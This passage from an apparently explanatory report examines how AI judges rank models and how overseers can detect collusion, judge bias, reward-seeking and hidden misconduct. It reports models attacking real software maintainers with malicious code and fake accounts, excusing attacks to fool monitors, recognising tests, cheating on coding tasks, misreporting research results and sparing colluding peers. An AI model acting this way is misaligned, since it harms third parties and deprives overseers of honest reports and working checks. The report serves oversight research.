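The second model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. A debater has more reason to look for faults than a model that is only asked whether a claim is true, so it may catch more errors. But the models in this experiment judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may overlap more when one model judges what another has written.

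An overseer can find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers by asking about each claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the overseer knows that they share at least 6 errors. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the overseer has no proof of a shared error.

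The check works worst on the most consistent models. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, but the contradictions proved only 2% to 11% of those claims false. There were even fewer contradictions to find in classifiers trained to treat opposite claims consistently. As with cycles, the check misses consistent errors because they produce no contradictions.

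### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors distort a ranking most when the judge shares them with only some of the contestants.

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models. The judges marked written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Models more similar to the judge got higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for each judge.

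This preference can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability.

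Hiding the models' names does little against such preferences. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge placed its own answer higher than outside judges placed it. Revealing who had written each answer reduced this preference by about 8%, so the judges evidently favoured something in the answers themselves. They also favoured answers from their own family by about the same amount, but that figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so the preference may not extend to the rest of the family.

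A judge's preference for models from its own family is hard to measure because those models may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies judges that never score their own outputs, cites earlier work that separates bias from quality with tasks that have checkable answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores instead. For answers from three models, it took each judge's preference, subtracted the human preference on the same question, and then subtracted the average preference of judges from other families. The remaining preference was not distinguishable from chance. The bias thus depends on the task and the judges, so an overseer has to measure it for each new judge instead of assuming a standard correction.

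### Scoring answers by what they predict

*Peer prediction* replaces the verdict with a score for how much a model's answer helps a third party predict other models' answers. Economists developed it to get people to report honestly when nobody could check their reports, as with product reviews. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it for language models.

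The third party is a language model that they call the expert, although it can be much weaker than the contestants. For each question, the procedure is:

1. Every contestant writes an answer without seeing the others.
2. The overseer picks one contestant as the source and another as the target.
3. The expert reads the question and gives a probability for the target's actual answer.
4. The expert reads the source's answer as well and gives a new probability.
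5. The source scores the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.
6. The overseer repeats this for every source, target and expert, and adds up each contestant's scores as a source.

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a 10% probability at first and 40% after reading the source's answer. The source scores log(0.4) − log(0.1) = 1.39, using natural logarithms. If the source's answer had misled the expert into lowering the probability to 5%, the score would have been −0.69.

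The expert never has to decide who is right. Qiu and colleagues show it three earlier questions with both contestants' answers so it can learn how the target tends to respond. The answers include the reasoning and typically run 300–1,000 words, so the reasoning counts for far more than the final result.

A contestant that knows more should score higher. A contestant that sees through a trick question can often guess which mistake others will make, and a detailed answer from it can give the expert enough information to guess that mistake too. A contestant that falls for the trick gives the expert little help in predicting the answer of a contestant that sees through it.

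### Why honesty should pay

An invented example shows the incentive. Alice and Bob answer a yes-or-no question. Each is equally likely to believe yes or no, and their beliefs match 80% of the time. The expert knows this and assumes that both are honest. Without Alice's answer, it gives Bob a 50% chance of answering yes. With her answer, it gives an 80% chance that his answer matches hers.

If Alice is honest, she scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 when Bob agrees with her and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 when he doesn't. Her average is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92. The alternatives do worse:

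| What Alice reports | Her average score |
|---|---|
| What she believes | 0.19 |
| Always yes | −0.22 |
| The opposite of what she believes | −0.64 |

Always saying yes was the best strategy when the overseer rewarded agreement. Here it loses points, because the expert treats Alice's answer as informative when it isn't.

Qiu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Honesty by all the contestants and experts is an equilibrium, meaning that none of them can raise its expected score by being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score, although another can give the same one. For example, if Alice and Bob both reversed every answer and the expert learned to expect it, Alice would still average 0.19.

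The theorem assumes that the contestants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. In the example, everyone knows that Alice and Bob agree 80% of the time. If the expert wrongly thought they agreed only 20% of the time, Alice would score −0.64 on average for honesty and 0.19 for lying. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic, since models learn from different data. They prove a second theorem for contestants and experts whose beliefs differ but come from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough contestants and experts and their beliefs don't differ too much. Roughly, a lie that would raise a contestant's score with one expert no longer raises it when many different experts share the scoring.

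Honesty in these theorems means reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is correct. Contestants that share a misconception can honestly give the same wrong answer, and each one's answer then helps the expert predict the others'. Peer prediction gives contestants a reason not to deceive, but it does not correct shared errors. The theorems also assume that contestants try to maximise this score, which current models have not learned to do, so only experiments can show whether the scores are useful for ranking such models.

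### How well it works

Qiu and colleagues used about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, Llama models with 405, 70 and 8 billion parameters tended to rank in that order.

One experiment tested resistance to deception by telling some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give convincing falsehoods, then checking how well peer prediction scores separated the two groups. For comparison, a judge of the same size as the expert marked each answer from 1 to 10. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's marks were worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the contestants were over 100 times the expert's size, and generally worked better as the gap grew. The judge never compared two answers side by side, though doing so might have helped it.

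Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of a weak expert by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer hardly needs a witness, so it makes little difference whether the witness is honest or lying. A juror who can't must rely on the testimony, so honest testimony helps a great deal and false testimony does much more harm.

The pattern held for a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, a more realistic case than a model instructed to lie. But the results varied across 36 combinations of expert and contestant, with the honest copy outscoring the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The highest figure came from an expert larger than the contestants.

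Peer prediction also worked as a training signal. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on a judge's scores worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

Scores that separate honest answers from deceptive ones need not separate correct answers from mistaken ones. In another test, with contestants of between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues measured how each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct:

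| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's marks |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are always low, but this doesn't explain why the correlation changed sign. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers scored lower on average than incorrect ones. An overseer would do best to use peer prediction with a much weaker expert and ordinary judging with a strong judge. Between these cases, it needs questions with known answers to find out which method works.

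How well the scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In general knowledge, ranking by peer prediction would therefore tend to put the less accurate models first. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' expectations differ more outside science, which would violate the assumption of shared beliefs. In general knowledge, one model's answer may also reveal little about the next model's, because there is no chain of reasoning to follow.

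### When many contestants deceive

The theorems compare honesty with deception by a single contestant and don't cover groups. Qiu and colleagues tested a group of four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, instructing one, two or three of them to deceive.

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when half the copies were deceptive, but results were mixed when three out of four were. Even then, a deceptive copy would on the whole have scored better by switching to honesty while the others continued to deceive.

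The copies followed the same instruction but did not coordinate their lies, so contestants that planned together might do better against a weak expert than these results suggest. The experiment also used only two expert models, so it can't show that weakness alone made the difference. Qiu and colleagues consider protection against collusion an open problem.

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) develops a theory in which repeated independent runs of one model replace a second contestant. This would reduce the risk of collusion by removing the model's potential partner, but it would increase shared error because runs of the same model share its misconceptions.

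### What an overseer can do

Including models from several developers reduces shared errors only a little, but it is still worthwhile because models with different owners have less reason to help each other. An overseer can also exclude matches between models from the same developer when fitting the ratings. In the example with four models, this would restore every rating to 1500. It discards few verdicts as long as each developer's models play enough matches against other developers' models.

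The overseer should withhold the opponent's identity and the consequences of losing from each contestant. In the peer-preservation experiments, the models had information about both the other model's history and the consequences of a low score. Anonymity can't stop a model from recognising a familiar style, and it does little to reduce a judge's preference for answers like its own. The judge should therefore come from outside the contestants' model families where possible, and the overseer should check the judge's preferences on questions with known answers.

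An overseer can spot traded wins in the table of results. In the example, the Bradley-Terry fit predicts that A will beat B 74% of the time, or in about 22 of 30 contests, give or take 5, but A has won all 30. The fit also predicts that A will beat C 63% of the time, but A has won only half of those contests. With 20 contestants there are 190 pairs, and nine or ten of them would fall outside a 95% margin by chance. An overseer should therefore look for pairs outside the margin that share a developer, or that stay outside it when the contests are repeated.

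An outlying pair may also have an innocent explanation, such as a style that exploits a particular weakness. The overseer can plant mistakes to help distinguish this from collusion. A model that reports planted mistakes to the judge when facing unfamiliar models, but doesn't report similar ones when facing a particular model, is probably colluding. If it doesn't report them whichever model it faces, it more likely can't detect them.

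Rewarding debaters for exposing errors discourages them from staying silent about each other's mistakes. Suppose two debaters spare each other because each values the other's survival as much as 2 points. If a confirmed error earns 5 points, and the overseer can confirm 60% of the real errors that a debater reports, reporting one is worth 3 points on average, which is more than the 2 points from sparing the opponent. Silence is even harder to maintain if models outside the match can also earn the reward, because every model that notices the error would have to stay silent.

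Contestants should earn the reward only for reporting errors that someone can confirm, for example by running a program or checking a quotation against its source. If the judge's agreement were enough, contestants could earn the reward with persuasive accusations, and the critics in Kenton and colleagues' work learned to invent quotations to persuade the judge. The overseer may also need to penalize false reports so that contestants don't report everything.

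No reward will reveal an error that every contestant has missed, so the overseer has to have experts check some of the claims that nobody disputed. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out the most suspicious of the claims that two models had both accepted. Of the 10% it ranked most suspicious, between 31% and 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. It did much worse on kinds of material it had not seen in training. Classifiers trained to recognise true statements from the same models' activations did better than the one trained to recognise shared errors. An overseer could train such classifiers on statements already known to be true or false, but would need access to the models' activations.

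## Ranking models by alignment

Even if an overseer prevents collusion and finds a judge that usually picks the better answer, the resulting ranking measures only capability. A ranking by alignment would have to order the models by how reliably they do what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is judging them.

### What good behaviour proves

A model can't fake a valid proof, so if a proof assistant accepts its work, the model can prove the theorem, whatever its motives. Failure is weaker evidence, because a model may fail on purpose. For alignment, the stronger evidence comes from failure, because a model that sabotages a project has shown that it will do so in some circumstances, while one that behaves well may be doing so only because someone is watching. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests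 advanced models, draws a related distinction between capability tests, which measure what models can do, and alignment tests, which must determine whether models will misbehave when they have the opportunity.

Asking models how they would behave doesn't show which is better aligned, because knowing the right answer is also an ability. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the challenge and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm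 resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the moment before this attack in a simulation. They edited the model's notes to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. It attacked in 3 of 25 runs even after the researchers added a section telling it not to. An overseer who ranked models by their answers to ethical questions would have placed Mythos 5 far too high.

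### How an average hides a disaster

Suppose models A and B face the same 1,000 scenarios, and a judge picks whichever behaved better in each. In 999 of them, A is slightly more helpful and candid. In the other, A deletes a hospital's patient records, while B does its job. A wins 99.9% of the contests and leads by 1,200 Elo points.

A verdict shows who won but not by how much, so deleting the records counts against A no more than a slightly curt reply would. If A's advantage in each ordinary scenario is worth 1 unit, A is the better choice only if deleting the records does less than 999 units of harm. If it does 100,000 units of harm, choosing A over B loses an average of 99 units per scenario.

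The overseer could have the judge score the severity of misconduct, but this helps only if the disaster happens during the test. If A causes a disaster in one of every 1,000 scenarios on average, a test of 200 scenarios has an 82% chance of containing none. The overseer would need about 3,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ranking models by their disaster rates takes even more scenarios. To tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 2,000, the overseer would need about 23,000 per model for the expected difference to exceed the margin of error.

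Real incidents can be much rarer than this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which showed signs of internet access, for cases like the one at UK AISI. The search found four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems, and no others as serious. All four happened in hacking tests built by one company, which had wrongly told the models they were offline.

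The counts of four incidents in 481 million transcripts and nine in 43 runs are both correct, but they come from very different situations. An overseer therefore gains more by finding situations that bring out misconduct than by adding ordinary ones, though the ranking will then depend on which situations it finds.

### Comparing conduct in the same scenario

The simplest alignment contest puts two models in the same scenario and has a judge choose the one that behaved better. A win means the judge preferred what it could see of the winner's conduct in that scenario.

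Automated behavioural tests make it easy to run many scenarios. An auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools, the model under test responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. These tests usually score each model separately, but an overseer can rank the models by their scores. Anthropic's Bloom, an open-source tool released in 2025, scored 16 models on four kinds of behaviour, including sabotage and self-preservation. Its developers also labelled 40 transcripts by hand. When Claude Opus 4.1 was the judge, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, though with so few transcripts the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. The people and the judge read the same transcripts, so their agreement suggests that the judge recognises visible misconduct, but it is not evidence that the models would behave the same way elsewhere.

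Järviniemi and colleagues ran a larger test of a single behaviour. They placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also recorded the main reason that each model's reasoning gave when it held back:

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
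| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

We can turn these rates into contests by giving the win to whichever model did not attack, and calling it a tie if both or neither did. GPT-6 Astra would then score 64% against Mythos 5, a lead of 100 Elo points, and Opus 5.5 would lead Mythos 5.1 by one point.

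GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 would be level, although GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it expected an attack to be difficult. An easier target might therefore separate them. The replay of the July incident did, because GPT-5.5 often continued an attack already under way and Opus 5.5 never did. Mythos 5.1 also attacked often in the replay, despite its rate of 0.3% in the 100 scenarios. The order of the safest models thus depends heavily on the scenario. The choice of auditor may matter too, since Opus 5 audited all eight models, including itself.

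### Searching for faults

An overseer can have one model search for a scenario in which another model, the target, misbehaves, instead of comparing the two models' conduct. The searcher wins if it produces a transcript of the misconduct and the overseer sees the same misconduct when it reruns the scenario. If the searcher finds nothing, the target wins, either because it has few faults or because the searcher is bad at finding them. Each model therefore needs two ratings, one for finding faults and one for withstanding searches, and only the second is about its alignment.

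The result also depends on how long the searcher may look. Suppose model A misbehaves in 5% of the scenarios that a searcher tries and model B in 1%:

| Scenarios the searcher may try | Chance of finding a fault in A | Chance of finding a fault in B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With 1,000 attempts, both models lose nearly every contest, so the ratings can't separate them. Recording how many attempts the searcher needed avoids this problem.

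An overseer should also run a separate search for each model, with the same budget for each. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog warns against comparing models on scenarios found in such a search, because those scenarios often include details tailored to the models the researchers were working on. Another model may misbehave less in them only because nobody looked for its weaknesses.

### Rating deceivers and detectors

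Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used separate ratings for a similar pair of roles. A deceiver tries to get past an overseer, and a detector tries to stop it. Each model played both roles in four games. The researchers compared its ratings with its general ability, for which they used its Chatbot Arena rating, and then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a deceiver with a 400-point lead in general ability:

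| Game | What happens | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers try to vote out a hidden killer | Helps both, detectors more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a flaw hidden in a program | Helps both, deceivers more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping | Helps the monitor, hardly the AI | 9.4% |

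Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, while a detector acting at random in the other three games would almost never win.

Engels and colleagues expect skill at any game to go through three phases as a model's general ability grows. Skill is flat while the model can't play at all, then rises, and flattens again once the model has mastered the game. They saw all three phases only in a simple counting game, in which players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running total and the first to reach 21 wins.

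In the rising phase, the slope determines how much a gap in general ability matters. Suppose a detector and a deceiver with equal general ability each win half the time. If the deceiver gains one rating point for each point of general ability, a 400-point lead in general ability leaves the detector with a 9% chance of winning. If the deceiver gains only a quarter of a point, the detector wins 36% of the time. Overseers should look for contests in which extra ability helps the detector more than the deceiver.

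Overseers can also split a large gap into steps, with each model that passes inspection overseeing the next. Suppose detector and deceiver ratings both rise one point for each point of general ability, but detectors have a 400-point head start. A detector then wins half the time against a deceiver 400 points ahead in general ability. With an intermediate model halfway up, the detector leads by 200 points in each step and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. Without the head start, splitting the gap lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%. The rates in the table assume the best number of steps and are projected from the fitted ratings, not measured in actual chains.

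The researchers told the models to deceive, so a deceiver rating measures how well a model deceives on request, not whether it would deceive unprompted. The rating also partly reflects skills other than deception. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at writing backdoors that worked, but the working ones were no harder to spot. The detector ratings are more useful for ranking by alignment, because they help an overseer find out whether a judge would notice misconduct.

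### Learning to please the grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a *grader* scores the model's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* how this can go wrong. They trained models to win the approval of people who had only a few minutes to check each answer. Approval rose but accuracy did not, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

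A model that tries to please its grader behaves just like an aligned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They wrote documents, such as fictional news articles and textbooks, according to which the grader rewards one behaviour and the developer's leadership wants the opposite.
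2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and measured how often each showed the behaviour.

The measure is the difference between the copies:

```
grader gap = rate when the grader rewards the behaviour
             − rate when the grader rewards the opposite
```

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader over its developers. The researchers changed the model's beliefs through training because a model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

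They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the work without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often two versions broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
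|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If an overseer tested both versions with a grader known to value honesty, the later version would keep its promise 91% of the time and the earlier version 76%. The overseer would rank the later version higher, although the earlier version's honesty depended much less on the grader.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks. This model's gap on a question of coding style was 86 points, and the original model's was 33. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 but did not replicate the result.

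Differences in training may matter here. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as pleasing the grader. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion earlier with a simpler model.

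Reinforcement learning can also improve behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. Scores rose on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is a reason to hope that good conduct carries over between situations. But benchmarks use graders, as training does, so a model that had become better at pleasing graders might also score higher.

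An invented example shows how such a model affects a ranking. Model A does what its developers intend, and model B does whatever it expects the judge to prefer. In 90% of scenarios the judge prefers the intended conduct, so both models behave well and each wins half the contests. In the other 10% the judge is mistaken, and B wins every time. B therefore wins 55% of all contests and leads by 35 Elo points. A more accurate judge would shrink this lead but could never put A ahead. If developers use the ranking to decide which models to build on, they will also select for models like B.

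### When the model suspects a test

Models can often detect when someone is testing them. UK AISI found that every model it tested, including Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from records of real use when asked to.

The table of attack rates is hard to interpret because the Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often but also said much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better aligned or only better at recognising tests. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In Anthropic's own simulation of an earlier incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially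 less often than Mythos 5, but still "at concerning rates".

Suppose two models never attack when they suspect a test:

| | Attack rate when it suspects nothing | Share of runs in which it suspects a test | Attack rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 5% | 19% |
| Newer model | 30% | 90% | 3% |

The newer model would rank first by a wide margin, yet it would attack more often in real use if it suspected nothing there.

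If the overseer knew in which runs the models suspected a test, it could leave those runs out and recover the rates of 20% and 30%. But models don't always say when they suspect a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, 45% of its answers included alignment. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative, because the most tempting opportunities are likely to look the most like tests, and if a model suspects a test every time, there will be no runs left to compare.

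A different suspicion, that its surroundings are simulated, can make a model look worse than it is, because it may attack only when it believes that nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, although it still broke the rules of its task. Correcting for both suspicions could change the models' ranking as well as the gaps between them.

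### Why faults may be easier to show than good conduct

Most of these problems make good behaviour hard to interpret, but a demonstrated fault is still a fault however well the model behaves otherwise. A fault can also be much easier to check than to find. For example, a judge who could never have planned the July attack can still see that Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a stranger. To confirm that a model has no such fault, the judge would have to know how it behaves in every situation.

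As in debate, a rival that wants to win has a reason to expose its opponent's faults, whether or not it is honest. The exception is a dishonest rival that would rather protect its opponent. Rerunning the scenario guards against a persuasive searcher convincing a weak judge of a fault that isn't there.

Rivals could also help expose misconduct that a model tries to excuse. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. It argued, for example, that an AI was running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Such excuses can mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed a similar incident at the company because the model's reasoning seemed to justify its actions. To rebut Mythos 5's argument about the file, a rival would only have to point out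 that human programmers use AI assistants too, which a weak judge can understand.

This approach fails if the target recognises every scenario the searcher can build as a test, because it then won't misbehave in any of them. The searcher may also succeed only with a scenario too contrived to occur in practice. Peer prediction doesn't require anyone to catch a model misbehaving. In some experiments it gave honest models higher scores than deceptive ones, but those experiments scored written answers rather than actions.

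Fault-finding therefore supports only a partial ranking. An overseer can rank a model with a serious, repeatable fault below one in which equally good searchers with the same budget found nothing. If the searchers find nothing in two models, the overseer has no basis for ranking one above the other.

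## Checking a ranking before relying on it

An overseer can fit the ratings, test them for cycles and vary the opponents, and still not know whether the ranking matches the models' real ability. Finding out requires information that the judge didn't have. The person who brings it in, here called the auditor, can run four checks, starting with the one that gives the most direct evidence.

### Tasks with known answers

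An *anchor set* is a group of tasks with known correct answers, mixed in with the other tasks so that the models can't tell which they are. The auditor ranks the models by accuracy on these tasks and compares the result with the judge's ranking. If the judge ranks one model above another that is clearly more accurate, the judge's ranking fails the check.

The auditor can check the ranking on problems that experts have solved but not published. The models can also predict future events or the results of experiments that a laboratory hasn't run yet, and the auditor can later compare their predictions with the outcomes. For programming tasks, the auditor can run the code.

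Running the code isn't always enough to catch cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, found that instead of fixing a bug, OpenAI's o3 sometimes downloaded a later version of the software that already contained the fix. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its score therefore depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. An auditor should read a sample of the successful runs and calculate the ranking with and without the suspicious ones.

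Even a perfect anchor set can't detect errors on tasks unlike those in it, and tasks that nobody can answer may be harder to judge than the anchors. The auditor should therefore include the hardest tasks whose answers can be obtained, and check whether the two rankings diverge as the tasks get harder.

### Why to measure outcomes instead of reading reports

When the task is a research project, a judge may see only the model's account of what it did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that shows how misleading such accounts can be. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a better way of training a language model. Human researchers had recently published such a method, which neither model had seen.

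On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure was 15% after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluding gains from improper reruns. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups explained the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or resembled earlier work. Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own. A judge comparing the two write-ups would have been comparing how well each model presented a weak result.

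Measuring the outcome has limits too. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score, but Owen and Bye believe it mostly remembered the human method. Someone who looked only at the score might have thought the model had invented the method itself. The auditor therefore has to rerun the final method, count how many attempts the model made, and check whether it could have already known the answer.

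### Models whose order is known

The auditor can also enter contestants whose order is already clear, such as the same model run with its full computing time, a quarter of it and a sixteenth of it. The auditor first confirms on the anchor set that more time makes the model more accurate, because on easy tasks it may not. If the judge then rates the three versions equally or in the wrong order, it can't detect differences of that size. The auditor can also enter one version under two names. The two entries should get the same rating, so a large gap between their ratings would mean that the margins of error are too small.

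Versions of one model share a style, so this check can't detect a judge that favours one developer's style over another's. A judge that prefers long answers may also pass, because a model with more time may write more. Capping answer length rules out that explanation for a pass.

Researchers can check a ranking by alignment by including a model they have trained to misbehave in a known way, like the one trained to cheat that Højmark and colleagues used to check their measure. The ranking fails if it doesn't place that model below the original version. Passing shows that the judge can recognise the planted fault, but a fault that arose during ordinary training might be harder to see.

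### A different judge

Next, the auditor has several judges rank the same contestants, including judges weaker than the original. Using weaker judges simulates the wider gap in ability that the original judge will face as models get stronger. If the order holds as the judges get weaker, the overseer has some reason to expect it to hold as the models improve. If models gradually change places, it probably won't.

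An extreme case shows how widening the gap can do this. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right on 80. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and model B on the same 80 and 15 more. Every extra correct answer contradicts the judge, so the judge marks it wrong:

| | Correct answers | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
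| Model B | 95 | 85 |

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that such a judge always reverses the order if every model is right wherever the judge is. Real models sometimes get questions wrong that the judge gets right. Llama-3 70B answered 79% of the questions on a multiple-choice benchmark correctly, but when it marked the ten best models on that benchmark, it badly disturbed their order, though it didn't fully reverse it.

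Judges also do worse on answers from models stronger than those they learned from. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to difficult mathematics problems, using answers from models that solved 17–26% of the problems. All nine judges were less accurate on answers from models that solved 42–50%, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on the stronger models' answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 points.

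A judge can fail on new material even when its ratings look normal. Kargi and Salinas moved their judges from a mostly English set of contests to a French one, where Qwen3-32B reversed its choice in 46.8% of comparisons when they swapped the order of the answers. An auditor can detect these reversals without knowing the correct answers. If the ranking uses a fixed opponent, the auditor should also vary it, because *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the choice of opponent matters about as much as the choice of judge.

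Changing the judge can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Kohli's nine judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes, so close agreement among several language models is weaker evidence than it appears.

### A model tuned to please the judge

The last check measures how far a model can rise in the ranking without becoming more accurate. The auditor takes a contestant from the middle of the ranking and has another model rewrite its answers to suit the judge, leaving every final answer unchanged. The auditor can try several versions of each answer and keep the one the judge likes best. The auditor then enters the rewritten answers as a new contestant. Its accuracy is the same as the original's, so any rise in rating comes from pleasing the judge.

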